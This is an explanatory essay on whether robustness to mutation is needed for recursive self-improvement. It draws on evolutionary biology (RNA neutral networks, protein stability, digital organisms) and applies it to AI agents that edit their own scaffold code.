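# Robustness to self-modification as a condition for recursive self-improvement

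## What does it mean for a system to be robust to its own modifications?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system changes itself in ways that also make it better at improving itself further. In 1965, before the process had this name, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and he called the runaway result an intelligence explosion. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the modern definition to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2001 and 2007 reserved the term for improvements to a system's capacity to improve, rather than to its performance on tasks.

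A system cannot improve without changing, but most changes to a complicated thing that already works will damage it. The systems biologist Kirschner (2013) remarked in *Beyond Darwin* that random changes to mechanical systems either do nothing or break them, whereas organisms often survive such changes. Conventional software seems to be fragile in the same way as machines. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, held that randomly altering letters in an ordinary program's source code cannot improve its performance. They cited a 1959 experiment in which Friedberg tried to evolve working programs by mutation and selection, but the mutations scrambled the programs' behaviour so thoroughly that selection had nothing to act on.

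Living things have improved through random changes, so something in how they are built must allow it. Many evolutionary biologists, and many researchers in genetic programming (the breeding of programs by mutation and selection), concluded that a line of descent improves readily only when most changes leave its members working. By the same argument, an AI system that rewrites itself will break itself more often than it improves itself unless it can tolerate its own edits.

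### What a system can change about itself

*Self-modification* is a lasting change that a system makes to its own code, instructions, weights or training procedure. A chatbot that criticises its draft answer and writes a better one has improved the answer without modifying itself. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. They treat the running conversation and the agent's working notes as a passing state, and count only durable changes to its configuration as self-improvement.

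Durable gains alone do not make self-improvement recursive. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a fixed procedure could produce a series of better agents without itself improving. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a criterion that is measurable in principle. A "recursive gain" occurs when a system helps to build a successor for which the next improvement of similar size takes less effort, or for which the same resources produce a larger one. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from each system to the next. Suppose a coding agent needs a hundred attempts to find an edit that raises its score by one point. If the edited agent finds the next comparable edit in eighty attempts, and its successor needs sixty-five, the process is recursive for as long as the pattern lasts. If every generation needs a hundred, the scores still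 rise, but this is ordinary optimisation. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) requires only that a retained change alter how the next improvement comes about. This test is weaker, because an agent could pass it by rewriting its own editing routine for the worse.

Most current AI agents consist of a large language model (a neural network that produces text) and a *scaffold* (the code, tools and instructions around the model that turn it into an agent). Such a system might change four things, and they break in different ways.

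Scaffold code is the ordinary software that calls the model, runs its tools and applies its edits. One wrong character can stop it, and restoring one file can get it running again. Written instructions are the prompts, notes and stored procedures that the model reads. They have no strict syntax, so a bad edit is more likely to make the agent behave worse, without any error message, than to halt it.

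Weights, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts, can be changed in steps as small as one likes. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) note that a small enough change to the weights predictably produces a small change in what the network does, whereas code changes in discrete jumps that often alter a program's behaviour dramatically. However, Ren and colleagues describe scaffold edits as typically faster and easier to reverse than weight changes.

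The last target is the pipeline that trains the system's successor, which includes the data, the training code, the evaluations and, usually, the people. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this whole loop, which can include human researchers. Whether this still counts as "self"-improvement depends on where one draws the system's boundary. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes a loop that can run through AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and infrastructure. A failed training run wastes computing time but leaves the current model working exactly as before. This difference from the other targets matters a good deal for robustness.

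### Five edits to a small program

The vocabulary for this comes from biology, and a short program is enough to introduce it. The Python function below counts the words in a text by splitting it at every space and counting the pieces.

```python
def count_words(text):
    words = text.split(" ")
    return len(words)
```

The function's author checks it on four texts: "yes", "to be or not to be", "The cat saw the dog", and the words "one" and "two" with two spaces between them. It gets the first three right. For the last, it returns three because it counts the empty piece between the two spaces as a word.

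The *genotype* of a system is its inherited description, such as DNA, source code or weights. Here it is the three lines of code. The *phenotype* is how the system built from that description behaves, which here means the answers the function returns. Before any edit, the function passes three of four checks.

| Edit to the genotype | Checks passed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Misspell `words` as `word` in the last line | 0 | crash |
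| Cut the text at commas, with `split(",")` | 1 | regression |
| Add a comment, which Python ignores | 3 | neutral |
| Put the text into lower case before cutting it | 3 | neutral |
| Write `split()`, which treats any run of spaces as one cut | 4 | improvement |

*Robustness* (short for mutational robustness) is the share of possible changes to a genotype that leave its phenotype working as before. For these five edits, it is two fifths. A *neutral change* has no measurable effect on the phenotype. A *regression* is the loss, through a modification, of something the system could do before. After the comma edit, for example, the function miscounts two texts that it used to count correctly. *Evolvability* is the capacity to produce heritable variants, some of which are improvements. Here, one of the five edits is an improvement.

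A *viable modification* is a change after which the system still runs and can still modify itself. Four of the five edits leave the function running. The second condition applies only to code in a system that edits itself, where it rules out some changes that the first condition allows. For example, an edit may disable the routine an agent uses to make edits without affecting its ability to solve tasks. The agent would still pass ordinary tests, but it could no longer produce improved versions of itself.

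These figures depend heavily on which tests and which edits are used. If the word counter's tests had not covered double spaces, the `split()` edit would have looked neutral too, and the measured robustness of the same code would have been 60% instead of 40%. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) measured the robustness of real programs by the same method, using each program's test suite in place of the phenotype. They deleted, copied and swapped pieces of existing code, and found that more than 30% of these changes were neutral. Random changes to single letters would presumably be neutral less often.

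Whether an edit has a measurable effect depends on how much scores shift under trivial changes. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) varied only the whitespace in part of the instructions given to two small language models. For one of them, the change in held-out test score ranged from a 1.7-point drop to a 4.2-point gain. Any claim that an edit to an agent's instructions was neutral has to allow for noise of that size.

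Neutrality may not last, either. The lower-case edit does nothing for a function that counts words. But if a later edit makes the function count *different* words, the lower-case version will treat "The" and "the" as one word, while the original will treat them as two. The edit that had no effect has then become part of an improvement. *Robustness, evolvability, and neutrality* (Andreas Wagner, 2005) argues that most neutral mutations, if not all, are neutral only in a particular environment and against a particular genetic background. The argument that robustness helps a *lineage* (a version of a system and its descendants) starts from this idea, since a lineage can drift along a *neutral network*, a set of genotypes with the same phenotype connected by single changes.

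The obvious objection is that robustness should hinder self-improvement. *Robustness and evolvability* (Wagner, 2008) explains that the more robust a system is, the less variation a given number of mutations produces, so the less evolvable it seems to be. If every possible edit to a program were neutral, no single edit would ever break or improve it.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built small language models that write out, from memory, the program that trains their offspring. Copying errors act as mutations. The program was 1,791 bytes long, almost all of it working code. Over three generations, 43 of 60 copies were exact, and none of the 17 with errors could reproduce. In one, the error changed the name of the file in which the program saved the trained offspring, so the next step looked for a file that did not exist. Hintze then followed a lineage whose program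 also carried 1,027 bytes of comments. An error turned "ever" into "evs." inside a comment, the mutant survived, and all 20 of its children inherited the change. The comments made the program more robust and allowed a mutation to be inherited, but they did not make it work better, because comments never run. Robustness can help a lineage improve only if it lies in parts of the genotype that can come to affect what the program does.

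### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that self-improvement depends on robustness has three versions, which differ in strength, and people who argue about it do not always have the same one in mind.

1. Robustness is strictly necessary and must come first. Until most changes leave a system working, it cannot improve itself for long.
2. Robustness raises the rate of improvement, but a fragile system can also improve, with more waste.
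3. Robustness is one of several ways to limit the damage that changes do, and others can replace it.

The word counter shows why someone might believe or doubt the strict version. If an editor chooses edits blindly and keeps every result, one edit in five crashes the program. If that risk stayed the same from version to version, a lineage would survive ten edits with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With a risk of one in a hundred, the probability would be about 90%. Under these assumptions, a fragile lineage fails long before it can improve much.

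If the same blind editor works on a copy, and the copy is kept only if it scores higher on the four checks, the editor will find the improvement after five attempts on average, whether the other four edits are neutral or fatal. A check that decides whether to keep a proposed modification is an *acceptance test*, and a store of earlier versions from which a lineage can restart is an *archive*. With the acceptance test in place, robustness matters only if the checks miss something important, if each trial takes a lot of time or computation, or if an improvement needs two edits and the version with only one of them has to survive in the meantime. Much of the disagreement is about how often those conditions hold for real systems.

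Robustness could speed up improvement even if good tests can substitute for it. But a single fragile system that kept improving itself behind a reliable acceptance test would refute the strict version. Biology does not clearly support the middle version. In *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability*, Lenski, Barrick and Ofria (2006) observed that some mechanisms that protect genomes, such as proofreading and repair, must reduce evolvability because they reduce the supply of beneficial mutations along with harmful ones. They thought it unclear whether robustness that comes from a high share of neutral mutations promotes or impedes evolvability. Harmful mutations can also serve as stepping stones, and may lead to more promising genotypes than neutral ones do.

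### Deliberate edits and random ones

By late 2026 the question had become practical. Most of the published agents that rewrite themselves edit a scaffold around a frozen model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes several, including STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits its own agent code and keeps an archive of the results. Laboratories also use their models to help build the next ones. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that generate training data, revise tools and workflows, and in some cases help improve the procedures that produce later versions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the published studies and found that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them. The studies did not establish self-improvement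 that reliably accelerates. Most of the public evidence is therefore about scaffolds, and there is fairly little about the pipelines that improve the strongest models.

All these systems edit on purpose, whereas most of the theory of robustness concerns random mutations. A *directed modification* is a change chosen for its expected effect, and it can be far more likely to succeed than a random one. In 2022, Lehman and colleagues planted up to five bugs in a short function that adds four bits and reports whether the sum is odd, then tested whether a single edit could repair them all. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as the number of bugs rose, and with five bugs it failed in all 100,000 trials. A language model trained on records of programmers' code changes could repair all five at once, though it had only 300 million parameters, which is small by present standards.

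A program's robustness to random edits is therefore poor evidence of how often a competent editor would break it. Anyone who understands the word counter goes almost straight to `split()` and never tries the comma. Similarly, if a skilled agent rarely damages its own code, that may be due to the agent's skill rather than the code's robustness.

Even a deliberate edit may not fix the failure it targets. Rong He examined 145 edits from the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which made each edit after seeing one task drawn at random from the agent's failures. Twelve of the edits repaired the task the system had seen, whereas about 16 would be expected if the choice of task had made no difference. In a controlled experiment, however, a small model, Qwen3-4B, repaired a given failure 20 percentage points more often when it saw that failure than when it saw a similar one. Editors evidently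 differ in how well they target the failures they see, so researchers have to measure this for each editor. Targeting is only part of what makes an edit good, because an edit that removes a cause common to all of an agent's failures repairs the one the editor saw no more often than the rest.

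## How can resistance to change help a lineage find improvements?

The objection that robustness reduces a lineage's variation is correct for any single genotype. The loss is easy to count in RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of units, written as the letters A, C, G and U. A chain of 30 letters has 90 neighbours, or sequences that differ from it in exactly one letter, because each position can change to any of three other letters. If 27 of those neighbours work just as the original does, the other 63 work differently, and one of them might be better. If 81 work as the original does, only nine are left that might be better.

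A lineage does not have to stay at one genotype, though. A neutral change moves it to a new sequence with its own neighbours, some of which may have phenotypes that no neighbour of the old sequence had. Robustness reduces the variation reachable from each genotype but lets the lineage search from more genotypes. This is a net benefit only if neutral changes can take the lineage far from its starting sequence and the phenotypes among its neighbours change as it moves.

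### Neutral networks

An RNA chain folds back on itself, and some of its letters pair up, mostly G with C and A with U. The pattern of pairs is the molecule's secondary structure, which researchers in this work treat as the phenotype. Computers can predict it from the sequence so quickly that researchers can compare the predicted structures of millions of sequences.

There are far more sequences than structures. For chains of n letters, Wagner gives 4ⁿ sequences and roughly 1.8ⁿ structures. With 30 letters, that is about 10¹⁸ sequences and 45 million structures, or an average of some 25 billion sequences per structure. The sequences are distributed very unevenly, however. Greenbury and Ahnert (2015) report in *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts* that 95% of the sequences of length 20 fold into a tenth of the structures.

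Schuster, Fontana and colleagues (1994), in *From Sequences to Shapes and Back*, found that the sequences for one structure are scattered over the whole space of sequences, and that single changes link them into extensive neutral networks. A molecule could therefore change letter by letter, keep its shape at every step, and end up far from where it began. They also found that every common structure lies within a small number of mutations of any sequence, relative to the length of the chain, a property they call *shape space covering*. A common alternative may still be more than one mutation away, but drift along a neutral network can bring a lineage within one mutation of it.

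It is not obvious that such networks should exist. In 1970 the biologist John Maynard Smith compared the problem to a parlour game in which players turn one word into another by changing one letter at a time, making a real word at every step: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues (2016) analysed the four-letter game in *Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness*. Of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, a Scrabble dictionary accepts 4,175, or about 0.9%. Each string has 100 neighbours that differ from it by one letter, so if valid words were scattered at random, a word would have on average slightly less than one valid neighbour, and most games would soon get stuck. Real words have about 11 on average, because English words resemble one another (74% of the four-letter ones have a vowel in second place). A string that differs from a word by one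 letter is therefore much more likely to be a word than a string picked at random.

The same reasoning gives a general threshold. A sequence of length L over an alphabet of K letters has (K − 1)L neighbours. For a path of neutral changes to keep going, each genotype needs on average about one neutral neighbour, so large neutral networks appear when

robustness > 1 / ((K − 1)L), approximately.

For RNA of length 30, this threshold is 1/90, or about 0.011. A sequence with a robustness of 0.3 has 27 neutral neighbours, far more than the one it needs. Greenbury and colleagues cite estimates for length 55, where the average structure accounts for about one sequence in 10¹³. If structures were distributed at random among the sequences, the average structure's robustness would be equally small, far below the threshold of 0.006. The average robustness is about 0.14. They conclude that most of this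 robustness comes from the way sequences fold, and that selection did not have to create it.

The threshold is much weaker than the claim that *most* changes must leave a system working, and it falls as genotypes get longer. Hintze's self-copying program, at 1,791 bytes, has 456,705 neighbours if each byte can take any of 256 values, so by this rule it would need a robustness of only about two in a million. But the rule assumes that the neutral neighbours are spread over the sequence. A single byte of comment in that program would add 255 neutral neighbours, and a lineage could drift among them without gaining access to anything new.

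Even when a structure is robust, the sequences that produce it may not form one connected network. To turn a G–C pair into a C–G pair, both letters have to change, and changing either one alone breaks the pair. Greenbury and colleagues explain that this splits the sequences for a structure with n pairs into around 2ⁿ separate networks, often of similar size. A structure with six pairs would have about 64. A lineage that changes one letter at a time can explore only the network in which it started, but an editor that could change both letters together would not face this barrier.

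### Robust sequences and robust structures

Wagner argued in 2008 that the paradox arose because people used "robustness" and "evolvability" to describe both single sequences and structures. A structure's robustness and evolvability are measured across all the sequences that fold into it.

| | Of a sequence | Of a structure |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Share of its neighbours that fold into the same structure | The same share, averaged over all sequences with that structure |
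| Evolvability | Number of other structures among its neighbours | Number of other structures among the neighbours of all sequences with that structure |

Greenbury and Ahnert devised a simple model that shows how the two columns can differ. A genotype is a string of 16 binary digits. The digits from the left end through the first "11" are the code, and each code produces a different phenotype. The digits after the code don't affect the phenotype.

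A string that begins with "11" has 14 other digits that are free to change, so its robustness is 87.5%, and only two single changes can give it a new phenotype. A string whose code fills all 16 digits has no neutral changes. Fourteen of its single changes lead to other working phenotypes, and the remaining two destroy the "11" and produce nothing. As individual genotypes, the fragile string therefore has access to 14 new phenotypes and the robust one to at most two.

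But only that one string produces the fragile phenotype, while 16,384 strings produce the robust one. When either digit of the opening "11" flips, digits that had no effect become part of the code. These digits differ from string to string, so the resulting phenotypes differ too. By Greenbury and Ahnert's formulas, single changes to the robust phenotype's strings can produce 986 other working phenotypes in total, compared with 14 for the fragile phenotype.

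Wagner found the same reversal in RNA of length 30. Across 75,000 sequences, robustness and evolvability had a rank correlation of −0.64, meaning that more robust sequences tended to have fewer new structures near them. But across 25,000 structures, the correlation was +0.55, meaning that more robust structures tended to be more evolvable.

Nobody can list 10¹² sequences for each structure, so Wagner sampled 100 per structure, counted the different structures around them, and multiplied the count by how common the original structure was. Commonness varied by a factor of about 1,600 in his larger sample, and it also correlates with robustness (0.64). A good part of the +0.55 correlation must therefore reflect the fact that robust structures have large networks. A separate measurement of how much neighbourhoods overlap gives the result more support. If the 100 sequences for a structure had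 all had the same structures around them, pooling them would have yielded 1% of the total that 100 wholly different neighbourhoods would give. The median was 60%, so a larger network does bring a lineage near new structures, not just more copies of the same ones.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern, though in a somewhat weaker form. Wagner treated every mutation as equally likely, but in real genomes some letter substitutions are more common than others. *Revisiting Robustness and Evolvability* (Partha and Raman, 2014) repeated the analysis with unequal probabilities. The negative correlation for sequences hardly changed. The positive correlation for structures was 0.68 with equal probabilities, 0.49 with a realistic bias and 0.39 with an extreme one. A lineage whose mutations are biased therefore seems to benefit less from a large network.

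The pattern also appears outside molecules. Richard Dawkins's biomorphs are branching figures that a short recursive procedure draws from nine whole numbers. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, examined all 46 million genotypes within a fixed range and found both correlations again. This result is relevant to software because a biomorph's genotype is in effect the input to a program. However, nine numbers that each move up or down by one are much simpler to vary than source code.

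### From a map to a population

All these correlations describe a fixed map of genotypes and phenotypes. *A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* points out that an argument based on them leaves out the dynamics of evolution. A network may border thousands of phenotypes even if no lineage survives long enough to visit more than a small part of the network.

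Wagner had tried to address this difficulty with simulations. He compared a common structure, which about one sequence in a thousand folds into, with a rare one, which about one in a million folds into. For each structure, he chose 20 starting sequences and filled a population with 500 identical copies of each sequence. In every generation, each sequence mutated once, and copies of the survivors replaced any that had lost the structure. After ten generations, the populations with the common structure had an average of 2,118 different structures within one mutation, compared with 874 for those with the rare structure. The common structure was more robust, so mutation killed fewer members of its populations and more distinct sequences accumulated. This diversity more than made up for each sequence having fewer different structures within one mutation.

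A lineage can have access to many structures without improving, and Wagner also tested a more demanding kind of evolvability. He picked some 37,000 pairs of structures at random and counted how many mutations a blind search needed to get from a sequence with one structure to a sequence with the other. The robustness of the starting sequence made practically no difference (the correlation was 0.01). A typical search passed through 63 other structures on the way, so its starting point soon stopped mattering. This limits what robustness can do for a lineage that needs one particular structure. However, unlike an organism or an agent that has to keep working while it changes, the search could abandon its original structure without penalty, so there were no deaths for robustness to prevent.

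### An intermediate level is best

*Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* (Draghi, Parsons and colleagues, 2010) models the trade-off, including selection and time. In a population of N individuals, each new offspring mutates with probability μ. Robustness, q, is the probability that a mutation is neutral. A mutation that isn't neutral gives the offspring one of the K phenotypes that its parent's genotype can reach, which are chosen at random from P alternatives. (K here is not the size of an alphabet.) A neutral mutation leaves the phenotype unchanged but draws a new set of K reachable phenotypes.

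At first every alternative phenotype is lethal. Then the environment changes, and one of the P alternatives becomes the fittest. The question is how long a mutant with that phenotype takes to appear.

Draghi and colleagues call an individual *adaptable* if the newly favoured phenotype is among the K that it can reach. To adapt, the population needs an adaptable individual to mutate to that phenotype. Robustness helps produce adaptable individuals but makes each of them less likely to mutate in this way. A mutation is neutral and makes its carrier adaptable with probability qK/P, while a mutation in an adaptable individual produces the favoured phenotype with probability (1 − q)/K. With K = 5 and P = 100, the values are as follows.

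| Robustness q | A mutation is neutral and its carrier adaptable | A mutation in an adaptable individual succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 2% |

Raising robustness from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the supply of adaptable individuals by five and cuts their chance of success by less than half. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 less than doubles the supply and divides the chance of success by five. As robustness increases, the average waiting time therefore falls at first and then rises. In simulations with 10,000 individuals and one mutation per thousand births, Draghi and colleagues found this pattern whenever K was well below P. The best level of robustness was higher when K was smaller relative to P.

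If K equals P, every individual is adaptable from the beginning, so neutral mutations don't help and robustness only delays adaptation. Robustness can therefore help only if K is smaller than P, meaning that the landscape has more phenotypes than any one individual can reach by a single mutation. RNA easily meets this condition: for sequences of length 40, Draghi and colleagues estimated K at about 19 and P at more than 60,000. In RNA folding, a neutral mutation replaced only about 30% of the reachable structures, but simulated populations still showed the same fall and rise. The pattern also held when the alternatives were moderately harmful instead of lethal.

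In this model, robustness affects how soon a population adapts, and low robustness can prevent adaptation only at the extreme of q = 0. A population with q = 0.1 still adapts, but later than one with q = 0.5. At q = 0 there are no neutral mutations and every mutant dies until the environment changes, so the population stays at its original genotype and adapts only if that genotype is already adaptable. Robustness above the optimum slows adaptation, although people sometimes conclude from Wagner's correlations that more robustness is better.

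However, Draghi and colleagues found that in larger populations, or at higher mutation rates, the relation between robustness and waiting time moves back towards the naive one, in which robustness simply lengthens the wait. Presumably a large population already contains adaptable individuals, whatever its robustness, and gains little from a better supply of them.

### Where robustness slows a lineage down

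Even when robustness helps a lineage, the benefit may come late. In *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, Elena and Sanjuán (2008) used Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate, compete and earn rewards for performing logical operations. They took the most robust and the most fragile of 62 evolved programs and put both in a new environment that rewarded eight tasks. There, 81% of the fragile program's mutations were harmful, compared with 53% of the robust program's. Each program founded 50 lineages.

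At a mutation rate of 0.3 per genome, the fragile lineages were ahead for the first 500 units of time and the robust ones afterwards. At a tenth of that rate, the robust lineages took 6,500 units to pull ahead. In a harder environment with 77 rewarded tasks, the results were mixed, and after 50,000 units the fragile lineages still seemed to be doing better at the lower mutation rates. When Elena and Sanjuán compared all 62 programs in that environment, the more robust ones tended to adapt slightly less well at both the lowest and the highest mutation rate.

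These experiments support the claim that the benefit comes late, but they are weaker evidence about its cause. In the eight-task environment, 6.6% of the robust program's mutations were beneficial, about twenty times the fragile program's share. Its lineages may have eventually won because more beneficial mutations were available to them from the start, rather than because they had drifted to better places. Across the 62 programs, robustness also correlated only modestly with eventual success in the simple environment, with a correlation never much above 0.26.

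A population that enters a neutral network at a single point also needs time to spread into the well-connected interior, and until it does, it lacks the network's full robustness. Blundell, Gallagher and Fink (2012), in *Regular neutral networks outperform robust ones by reaching their top growth rate*, call the ability to reach the long-term growth rate quickly *regularity*. It compares a population that starts evenly spread over the network with one that starts in its final, settled distribution. A regularity of 0.67 means that the evenly spread population ends up 67% as large as the settled one, because mutation killed more of its members along the way.

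Blundell and colleagues simulated competition between two RNA structures, with 500 molecules of each and one mutation for every ten copies. One structure had a robustness of 0.33 and a regularity of 0.97. The other had a higher robustness, 0.46, but a regularity of only 0.67 because its network had a long, thinly connected arm. When the populations had settled before competing, the more robust structure won all 100 runs. When they had not, the less robust structure won 10 of 100 runs, mainly those in which the more robust one started on the arm.

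Their formula for when the advantage passes from one structure to the other divides the logarithm of the ratio of regularities by the logarithm of the ratio of growth rates. The growth rates here are 0.946 and 0.933 per generation, so the crossover comes at about 27 generations. If conditions change more often than every 27 generations, the less robust structure does better on average. The contest tested which structure survives rather than which finds improvements, but a lineage that dies out early finds none, and a network's average robustness does little to protect a lineage that starts at its edge.

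Neutral drift can also find fewer new structures than the number of steps suggests. Neutral neighbours tend to have similar structures around them, so each step reveals less than a jump to a random point on the network would. Greenbury and colleagues measured a related kind of clustering in RNA of length 20. A structure that occurs once near a sequence tends to occur there several times, and to be absent from other neighbourhoods where one would expect it. For one pair of common structures, a sequence with the first had a 12% chance of having the second among its neighbours, compared with 20% if the second were spread evenly. They also cite a simulated walk through the sequences for a transfer RNA of 76 letters, in which each step gave access to about 20 new structures, although every sequence has 228 neighbours. This unevenness significantly slows discovery in a population whose members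 all share the same sequence, whereas a population spread over many sequences can average out much of it.

Drift may not find the best available improvement first. In simulations with biomorphs, Martin and colleagues gave a population two possible improvements, one of them fitter but produced by fewer genotypes. Over a range of fitness values, the more common but less fit one took over the population first because it turned up sooner. Phenotypes with large networks are easy to find and mutations often leave them unchanged, so a lineage can settle on one while a better, rarer phenotype is still undiscovered.

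### A single system that edits itself

The argument so far holds only if a population spreads over a network or has a great deal of time. A single self-editing system has only one genotype at a time. Wagner simulated something close to this case, with populations of ten in which only one sequence in a hundred mutated per generation. Most of the time all ten were identical, so the population moved over the network almost like one wandering individual. Populations with robust structures still encountered more new structures, because fewer of their mutations were fatal. But those runs lasted 10,000 generations, far more than an agent could complete if it had to pass a resource-intensive set of tests in each one.

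Drift also requires the system to keep changes that don't affect the score. An acceptance test that keeps a modification only if the score goes up rejects these neutral changes along with the harmful ones, so the lineage stays at one genotype until an improvement appears among that genotype's direct neighbours. Under this rule, Wagner's negative correlation for single sequences applies, and robustness only leaves fewer neighbours worth trying. A test that accepts ties would allow drift. A noisy test would also allow it, though less deliberately, because some neutral edits would look like gains. An archive comes closer to a population, provided it holds versions that score the same but differ internally and the system sometimes restarts from them.

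Whether K is smaller than P is harder to judge for a deliberate editor. A language model can replace a whole file in one edit, so in principle it can get from any program to any other, and K is as large as P. Robustness would then only delay improvement. In practice, the edits a model is likely to propose may be a tiny fraction of those the programming language allows. The relevant K is the number of different behaviours those likely edits would produce, which could be very small for a hard problem. Editors also favour some proposals over others. If that preference is strong, Partha and Raman's results with unequal mutation probabilities suggest that a large neutral network would help such an editor less than it would help a blind one.

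It also matters whether a neutral edit changes which behaviours the editor can reach next. In RNA, it does so through the chemistry of folding. In a self-editing agent, it could also do so because the editor reads the code before changing it. Renaming a variable or splitting a long function in two doesn't affect what a program does, but it might well lead a language model to propose different changes afterwards. Even adding a comment could have this effect, although it could not affect random mutation. One could measure this by making a neutral edit, collecting a hundred proposals for the next change to the old version and a hundred for the new one, and counting how many of the resulting behaviours appear in only one of the two sets. If the sets hardly differ beyond what chance would produce, neutral drift would do little to help that agent find improvements, however robust its code is.

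## Did robustness come before adaptability in living things?

Wagner's correlations show that robust structures give a lineage access to more new phenotypes, but they don't show which came first. Robustness may have made adaptation possible, or lineages may have adapted first and become robust later. Something else, such as the way molecules fold, could have produced both. To test the order, researchers have to change a lineage's robustness and then see whether it adapts faster.

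### Conrad's bootstrapping argument

Michael Conrad, a computer scientist who studied evolution, argued that structures able to absorb mutations spread first and make later adaptations possible. *The geometry of evolution* (Conrad, 1990) starts from two conflicting requirements. An organism has to be stable enough to survive everyday disturbances, but it also has to be able to reach better designs through single mutations. Conrad reasoned that gaining parts and interactions makes better designs easier to reach, because the organism can then change in more directions, but that the extra parts also tend to make it unstable.

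He relied on a result by the ecologist Robert May about systems whose components interact at random. Suppose there are m components, any two of them interact with probability C, and the average strength of an interaction is s. A large system of this kind is almost certain to be unstable when

s√(mC) > 1.

With 100 components and half of all pairs interacting, s must stay below about 0.14. With 400 components, the limit falls to 0.07. A complex organism can therefore meet both requirements if its interactions are numerous but weak. Spare components that do the same job and compartments that stop a disturbance from spreading also help. Conrad's main example was a protein, held in shape by many weak bonds. He compared the bonds to mattress springs, because the more there are, the less it matters if one breaks.

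Biologists often picture evolution as a walk over a landscape in which height stands for fitness. A lineage on one hill can't easily reach a higher one if it has to cross a valley of unfit genotypes. But each additional gene or amino acid gives the lineage another direction to move in, which may let it follow a ridge around the valley. Conrad called such a route an *extra-dimensional bypass*.

Conrad also estimated how much time a bypass saves. Let A be the population size and p the probability of one particular mutation per birth. If two mutations are harmful separately and have to occur together, the wait is about 1/(Ap²) generations. In a bypass, the lineage instead acquires m mutations that add buffering and then v mutations that improve the organism, one at a time. The wait is then less than about (v + m)/(A′p) generations, where A′ is the smallest number of carriers at any stage. Conrad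 set p at one in ten billion. If the bypass takes 20 steps and carriers always make up at least 1% of the population, it is about five million times faster than waiting for the double mutation. The formula ignores the risk that a small group of carriers dies out by chance, so the real saving is presumably smaller.

The buffering may at first be useless to the organism, or even a disadvantage. But useful traits are more likely to appear in individuals that have it, and when selection spreads such a trait, the buffering spreads too. The lineage then starts its next round of adaptation with more buffering. Conrad called this bootstrapping. In each round, robustness comes before the adaptation it makes possible, but over many rounds the two alternate. The argument does not require a lineage to be highly robust before it first adapts.

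Conrad also thought that DNA with no function would contribute little. It can drift freely, but while one part drifts towards something useful, the rest will probably drift towards something harmful.

### Experiments that changed robustness first

Proteins are a good test of the argument because most mutations make a protein's folded shape less stable, and a protein that doesn't fold doesn't work. *Protein stability promotes evolvability* (Bloom, Labthavikul and colleagues, 2006) compared two versions of a cytochrome P450 enzyme that differed at only 8 of 464 positions. Ten minutes of heating destroyed half of the less stable version at 47°C and half of the more stable one at 62°C. Both did their usual job almost equally well, so the extra stability made little difference before the enzyme mutated.

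Bloom and colleagues introduced random mutations into both versions, averaging 4.5 per gene, and tested the mutants on five substances the enzyme did not normally process. They had first run the same comparison on a simulated protein.

| | Less stable parent | More stable parent |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated protein: mutants that fold | 35% | 46% |
| Simulated protein: mutants that bind a new target better | 15 | 56 |
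| Real enzyme: mutants that fold | 33% | 61% |
| Real enzyme: mutants with a new or improved activity | 4 | 13 |

Seventeen improved enzymes is a small sample. If the two parents had been equally evolvable, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would still occur about one time in twenty. The individual mutations are stronger evidence. One placed a positively charged amino acid in the pocket where the enzyme holds its target, which allowed the stable enzyme to act on the painkiller naproxen but lowered its heat tolerance by 8°C. When Bloom and colleagues made the same change in the less stable parent, they recovered only misfolded, inactive protein. The enzyme needed more stability before it could gain this function, and adding that stability opened a bypass of the kind Conrad described. But another mutation, which improved activity on a different drug, worked in both parents, so a less stable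 protein can also improve, though fewer improvements are open to it.

*Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability* (Zheng, Guo and Wagner, 2020) describes an experiment in which stability evolved, rather than being supplied by the researchers as in the previous experiment. They put the gene for a yellow fluorescent protein into bacteria and mutated it in every round. For the first four rounds, they kept the brightest 20% of cells in four populations, every cell that glowed above background in another four, and all cells in the last four. They then selected all twelve populations for green fluorescence for another four rounds, keeping only about one cell in 10,000.

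The strongly selected populations turned green fastest, even though the weakly selected ones entered the second phase with more genetic variety. Only two mutations shifted the colour from yellow to green, and neither was more common in the strongly selected populations at the start of the second phase. Those populations had the advantage because their proteins tolerated further mutations better. When Zheng and colleagues mutated the populations again at the end of the first phase, the strongly selected ones had 1.24 times as many cells that still glowed yellow as the weakly selected ones, and 13 times as many as the unselected ones. Five mutations that helped the protein fold accounted for much of this. Zheng and colleagues estimated that more than three quarters of these mutations' benefit to green fluorescence came from robustness, and the rest from added brightness.

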